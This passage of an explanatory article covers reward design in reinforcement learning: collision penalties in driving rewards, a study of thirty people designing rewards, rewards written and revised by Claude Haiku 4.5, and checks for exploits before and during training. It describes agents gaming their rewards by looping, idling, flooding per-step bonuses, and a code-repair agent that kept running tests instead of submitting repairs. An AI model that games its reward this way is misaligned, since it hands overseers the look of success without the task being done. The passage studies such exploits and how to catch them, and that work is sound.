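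The step cost lowers this standard further because it penalizes waiting. If parking returned 0, the car would have to travel about 260 metres between crashes.

All nine rewards permit crash rates at least about 2,000 times that of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The calculations use assumed speeds and distances, and one of the rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is far too large for better estimates to close. The calculations don't show that the trained cars drove this badly, because arriving safely still earned the most reward.

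Raising the penalty creates the opposite problem by discouraging the agent from driving at all. To require 1,000 kilometres between crashes, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 90,000. Staying parked would then score better than driving until the agent could cross safely 99.998% of the time, which it can't learn to do without driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves, but they tested neither.

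### Thirty people design a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that designing rewards by trial and error is common outside driving too. Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used it for their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people who each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates, all of whom had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning.

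In the Hungry Thirsty task, food and water are in different corners of a small grid. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have been enough, because every available algorithm could learn from that. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. Many of these errors did not show up in easy layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions were correct, but only 14 were correct in every layout.

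One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Eating earns 1 per step, but thirst returns after about ten steps. If the water is nine steps away, walking back to it loses about 9, almost everything the agent gained. Drinking earns 0.3 per step without walking. The bonus for being only hungry, an intermediate state, has the same effect as the intermediate-state bonus in Marklund and colleagues' three-state environment.

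Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how people chose the reward values. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) overfitted their reward, meaning they fitted it too closely to one algorithm or group of settings. The test was easy to fail because they counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier reward by the same person did better with any one of three standard algorithms, by as few as four extra steps without hunger per episode.

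A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that a reward's success depends on the training settings. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The ranking with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at γ = 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). A designer who changes the discount factor or the algorithm should therefore test the reward again.

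### Rewards that a language model writes and repairs

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model design rewards by trial and error. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for nine grid worlds and four simulated robots, and PPO agents trained with those functions. In the refined version, each agent first did a short trial run. The language model then received the run's reward and success rate, with warnings about likely faults, and could revise its function up to three times.

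One recurring failure was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. The other was that the language model got details of the environment wrong, for example by confusing the number for "turn left" with the number for another action. Less often, bonuses were too small to help.

A clear case of flooding occurred in DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door on the way to its goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so if finishing earns 1, fifty steps forward earn just as much. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

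Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish one-time milestones from repeated per-step bonuses. The total from per-step bonuses grows with the length of the episode, so an agent can earn more by finishing late than by finishing early. The loop inequality implies that an agent gains by staying in a state whenever the bonus for being there exceeds the step cost, because the loop is only one step long.

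Another first draft for DoorKey mixed one-time and per-step bonuses. It gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door and 0.01 for each step holding the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The final revision kept only the one-time bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long. Success rose from 29% in the first trial run to 99% in the final run, though the final run was also six times as long.

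The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Environment | No shaping (%) | First draft (%) | Refined (%) | Written by a person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

On the last two tasks, agents did best without any shaping. The gains on the first three also overstate the value of refinement, because the first drafts came from a less informative prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on DoorKey and KeyCorridor with three language models, giving both versions the same detailed instructions. Refinement then changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

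Much of the benefit seems to come from a general list of common mistakes. When the model received only the numbers from each trial run, KeyCorridor agents succeeded 11.5% of the time. Adding the list raised this to 70.7%, without any diagnosis of the particular reward.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can write a few simple policies by hand and calculate what each would earn. An honest success should earn more than a policy that:

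- does nothing until time runs out;
- fails as quickly as possible;
- repeats one cheap action, for each such action;
- does something and undoes it, over and over;
- does any of the last two for most of the episode and then finishes the task.

The designer should also score a real attempt at the task that fails. The junction reward passes the test above because crossing earns 0.8 and parking earns −1, but an agent that crosses safely less than 83.5% of the time still gets a higher average reward by parking. The designer can compare that threshold with an untrained agent's success rate for warning that the agent may learn to end episodes early or do nothing.

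Knox and colleagues showed by calculation that scoring an idle policy can expose faults in published rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods for automated reward design, tested scripts on a simulated humanoid robot. One script made the robot hop while facing backwards, and another made it rock in place. They earned about as much from the standard rewards for walking and crawling as the best trained policies did.

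The benchmark also includes CARD, a method that automates a similar check. CARD keeps recordings of earlier attempts and trains on a new reward only if that reward scores the successes above the failures. The benchmark didn't measure the effect of this step alone. The advice to use scripts that fail quickly, or that do and undo an action, is based on the arithmetic of exploits. None of these studies compares designers who run such checks with designers who don't.

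### Checking during training

During training, the designer should log each reward term separately, along with episode length and how often the agent takes each action. Action counts showed that the code-repair agent kept running tests instead of submitting repairs. The case for logging reward terms separately is mostly common sense. In the benchmark, giving a language model feedback on each term was not among the four design choices that clearly helped, but the benchmark didn't test whether a person could spot an exploit in a log of those terms.

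Wang and colleagues tested an automatic warning for episodes that earn high rewards without succeeding, triggered when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. In a small test with three runs per version, KeyCorridor agents succeeded 71% of the time with the warning and 100% without it, apparently because false alarms led the language model revising the rewards to spoil good ones. Simulated running robots had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero. The warning therefore appeared every time, and the model removed useful reward terms. The warning also misses agents that loop first and then finish the task.

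The designer should also review the episodes with the highest returns. Knox and colleagues suggest testing a suspicious behavior by editing it out of the recorded episode and calculating the return again. Cutting one round trip out of a looping episode in the corridor lowers the return by 0.8, so the reward function rewards the loop. The designer also has to log force, because people can't see it in a video. In the benchmark, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

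### Exploits that nobody scripted

Scripts can test only the exploits that a designer thinks of. Eight actions form only 28 pairs to alternate but 32,768 sequences of five, and a language model's actions can be any text. A list of simple scripts would not have included the CoastRunners boat's carefully timed circle. Reading the highest-reward episodes can reveal such a loop, but only after the agent has found it during training.

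A script can also pass in one environment and fail in another, as the easy layouts of Hungry Thirsty suggest. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer. In tests with simulated designers, this led to better driving rewards than choosing environments at random or the ones that looked hardest. One useful case was a road with only two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed.

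The simulated designers always worked from the correct reward, but a real designer may misjudge what the search finds. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its check, which compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the reward function's ranking. If the person's stated ranking is wrong, the check can make a bad reward look sound.
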